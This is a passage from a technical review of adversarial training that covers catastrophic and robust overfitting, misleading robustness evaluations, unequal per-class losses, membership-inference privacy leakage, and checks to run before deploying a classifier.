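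Training doesn't correct this collapse because it barely changes the training loss. Pan moved the network's weights in a straight line from an average of recent versions, which was robust, to the collapsed version. Along the way, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robust accuracy.

Researchers disagree about why a random starting point helps. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that it makes perturbations smaller on average, and that a single gradient step is a better approximation for smaller perturbations. In the same paper, one-step training with a random start still had lower robust accuracy than ten-step PGD training at ε = 16 (22.24% versus 30.65%). *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the network still collapses, but the random start helps it recover. In support, it reports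 that FGSM training without random starts stayed robust overall when a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse.

Newer remedies vary the attack's step size, start from earlier perturbations or penalise a network whose output changes sharply between the original and the attacked image. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared about twenty fast methods with the same networks and training settings. The best came within half a point of PGD training on CIFAR-10 in less than half the time. One of these, NuAT, had 50.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 10.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, where PGD training with averaged weights reached 19.8%. Pan and Yao attributed NuAT's failure to a penalty that is too strong for harder data sets.

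Pan's remedy keeps a running average of the weights over roughly the last five passes through the data, so a collapse that takes 75 batches barely affects the average. If accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best, the program replaces the current weights with the average. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this safeguard, compared with none of four that used it. The runs with the safeguard averaged 50.45% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

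Only one of the four guarded runs needed the guard, so the evidence for it is weaker than these totals suggest. That run finished at 50.61% with the 8-point threshold, but at 7.94% with a 10-point threshold, which triggered the reset one epoch later. The guard can't rescue plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights.

High dimension alone doesn't cause a collapse. Wong and colleagues trained ImageNet networks with one attack step per update, on images with at least 150,528 features, and the networks kept 30.2% robust accuracy at ε = 4, close to the 31.1% from free training. For a linear classifier, the collapse can't occur, because one step finds the worst ℓ∞ attack. It is unclear whether malware detectors suffer the same sudden collapse. Most of Al-Dujaili and colleagues' detectors had little resistance to attacks other than the one used in their training, but they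 were trained with 50 attack steps per update instead of one.

### Robust overfitting

PGD training has a problem that develops more slowly. After a certain point, further training makes the network better at resisting attacks on its training images but worse at resisting attacks on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) called this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and found it on every data set they tried. The table shows robust accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD attacks.

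| Data set | ε | Best during training | At the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 8 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 points |
| ImageNet | 4 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 points |

ℓ2 training cost 1.2 to 5.7 points on the three sets of small images and 31.8 points on ImageNet. It would be tempting to blame the number of features, but the ImageNet test differs in other ways. Rice and colleagues continued training networks that another group had published, and the final ℓ∞ result varied by about 9 points.

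Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020) give an intuitive explanation for the decline in robust accuracy in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*. The network must assign the correct label to each training image and to everything within the budget around it. This requires a more complicated boundary, and with too few training images, the boundary fits the surroundings of those images instead of the general pattern. The decline usually begins soon after the developer lowers the learning rate, which lets the network fit such details. Larger networks also decline, but their best and final robust accuracy both tend to be higher.

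The standard remedy is early stopping, in which the developer sets aside some training images, attacks them after every epoch and keeps the version of the model with the highest robust accuracy on them. With 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images, Rice and colleagues chose a version whose robust accuracy was within 0.2 points of the best they could have picked using the test set. Penalties on large weights and two kinds of image augmentation, each used without early stopping, did worse. Only combining early stopping with extra unlabelled images clearly did better than early stopping alone, raising robust accuracy from 53.1% to 59.8%, though they chose the 59.8% version using the test set.

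Early stopping also accounts for much of the lead that TRADES appeared to have over PGD training in older comparisons. With the same type of network, PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with the 56.6% originally reported for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

Averaging the weights also helps. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, which already selects the best epoch, averaging raised the robust accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 from 44.3% to 50.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 85.4% to 82.4%. Jeddi and colleagues take a network that has finished standard training and train it adversarially for a short time, with a learning rate that rises slowly and then falls fast. They report better robustness than full PGD training with about a tenth of the computing.

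*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes that both kinds of overfitting occur because the network stops using features shared by several classes. In the experiment on one-step training, a measure of these features dropped sharply when the network collapsed. The drop may be a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause.

Robust overfitting is poorly documented outside images. The raw-byte malware detectors of Lucas and colleagues became more robust throughout training, but training made only about one pass through the data, so the detectors had little chance to memorise individual files.

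### Weak tests and false confidence

A collapsed network can still have high accuracy under a weak attack. During the collapse that Pan recorded, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the network. Researchers call this gradient masking. The network's gradients no longer point towards damaging changes, so an attack that follows them for only a few steps fails to find the damaging changes that still exist.

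More steps don't always solve the problem. Pan and Yao tested each method with fifty-step PGD and with AutoAttack. The table gives averages over three CIFAR-10 runs.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Fifty-step PGD | AutoAttack | Training time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.4% | 46.3% | 44.3% | 116 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.5% | 117 |
| LIET (one step) | 80.7% | 56.0% | 50.0% | 43 |
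| SSAT (one step) | 84.8% | 51.5% | 38.3% | 35 |
| ELLE (one step) | 77.8% | 47.2% | 32.5% | 49 |

SSAT is three times as fast as ordinary PGD training. It is 5 points more robust when evaluated with PGD, but 6 points less robust when evaluated with AutoAttack. LIET also falls from first place to second when AutoAttack replaces PGD in the evaluation.

An average over several runs can hide one that failed. ELLE's AutoAttack results had a standard deviation of 25 points, which would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%. By the same arithmetic, the failed run would still have scored about 37% under fifty-step PGD, so a developer who trained one network and tested it with PGD could easily have missed the failure.

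This harm also occurs with high-dimensional inputs other than images. The DREBIN detector trained on PK-Greedy appeared safe when tested with that attack, but the training gave it almost no added protection against EvadeDroid. AutoAttack isn't a suitable test for malware detectors because it doesn't account for which changes leave a program working.

### Unequal losses between classes

Average accuracy can also hide a class that the classifier protects badly, and an attacker could target that class. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, examined a PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of images in each class. Its clean accuracy was 93% on cars and 65% on cats, and its robust accuracy was 67% on cars and 17% on cats.

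Cats are hard to tell from dogs even without an attack, and adversarial training makes small differences between similar classes harder to use. Xu and colleagues regarded the disparity between classes as a product of adversarial training. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, had found a disparity in standard networks too, and concluded that adversarial training tends to enlarge it. Xu and colleagues proposed giving more weight, or a different attack budget, to classes that fall too far behind.

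The problem also occurs with data other than images. Adversarial training made STG miss more deaths among intensive-care patients, and it made TabNet and the most robust Windows detector of Al-Dujaili and colleagues raise more false alarms. STG's overall accuracy rose and the Windows detector's barely changed, so neither figure would have revealed the shift. With two classes, developers can usually correct part of such a shift by moving the decision threshold, if they notice it.

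### Leakage of who was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, someone who has a person's record tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. If the model predicts a disease and all its training data came from one clinic's patients, a correct guess that the record was used reveals that the person was a patient there. The attack works because models are usually more confident about examples they were trained on.

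Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, found that robust training could multiply an attacker's advantage over random guessing by up to 4.5 when the attacker guesses whether an example was in the training set. If guesses about a standard model are right 55% of the time, an advantage 4.5 times as large would raise that to 72.5%. The likely reason is that robust training fits the model to the surroundings of each training example as well as the example itself, which gives each example more influence on the model.

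Robust overfitting can reveal which images a network was trained on. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* had 100% robust accuracy on its training images and 45.8% on new ones. Suppose someone adversarially perturbs an image, then guesses that it was in the training set if the network still classifies it correctly and that it was new otherwise. With equal numbers of training and new images, these guesses would be correct about 77% of the time.

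Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, qualified the original finding. A standard model can overfit more than a robust one, depending on the amount of training data, so greater robustness doesn't necessarily worsen privacy. More data and early stopping should both reduce the leak of membership information, since they narrow the gap between training and test performance.

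Song and colleagues tested only images, including photographs of faces. Genetic and medical records would be more worrying, because they are sensitive and studies often have few people and many features. For linear models, adversarial training could either increase or reduce the privacy risk. With a small budget, it fits every training example exactly, so an error of zero would reveal that a person took part in the study to anyone who knew their record and measured trait. A larger budget prevents the exact fit and might protect participants better than a model with no penalty.

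### Checks before a model is used

Most of these failures are easy to detect with held-out data and a standard model for comparison.

| Possible harm | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Train a standard model on the same data and attack both; repeat with half the data | The standard model is more robust, or the benefit of adversarial training shrinks quickly with less data |
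| Catastrophic overfitting | Run PGD with at least ten steps on held-out inputs after every epoch | A sudden drop, especially if clean accuracy rises |
| Robust overfitting | Plot the same results over the whole run | A steady decline after an early peak |
| Misleading test | Add AutoAttack for images, or several attacks that keep the program working for malware; train with several random seeds | Large differences between attacks or seeds |
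| Unequal classes | Report clean and robust accuracy, or false alarms and misses, for each class | One class far below the average |
| Privacy leakage | Run a membership inference attack on equal numbers of training and held-out records | Guesses clearly better than 50% |

A held-out set of 1,000 images is large enough to catch a collapse, but too small to measure each class precisely. With ten classes, the margin of error is about 10 points per class. Tests during training can't replace the final test. Pan reports a run in which the model kept a high PGD score on held-out images even though it was no longer robust on the test set.
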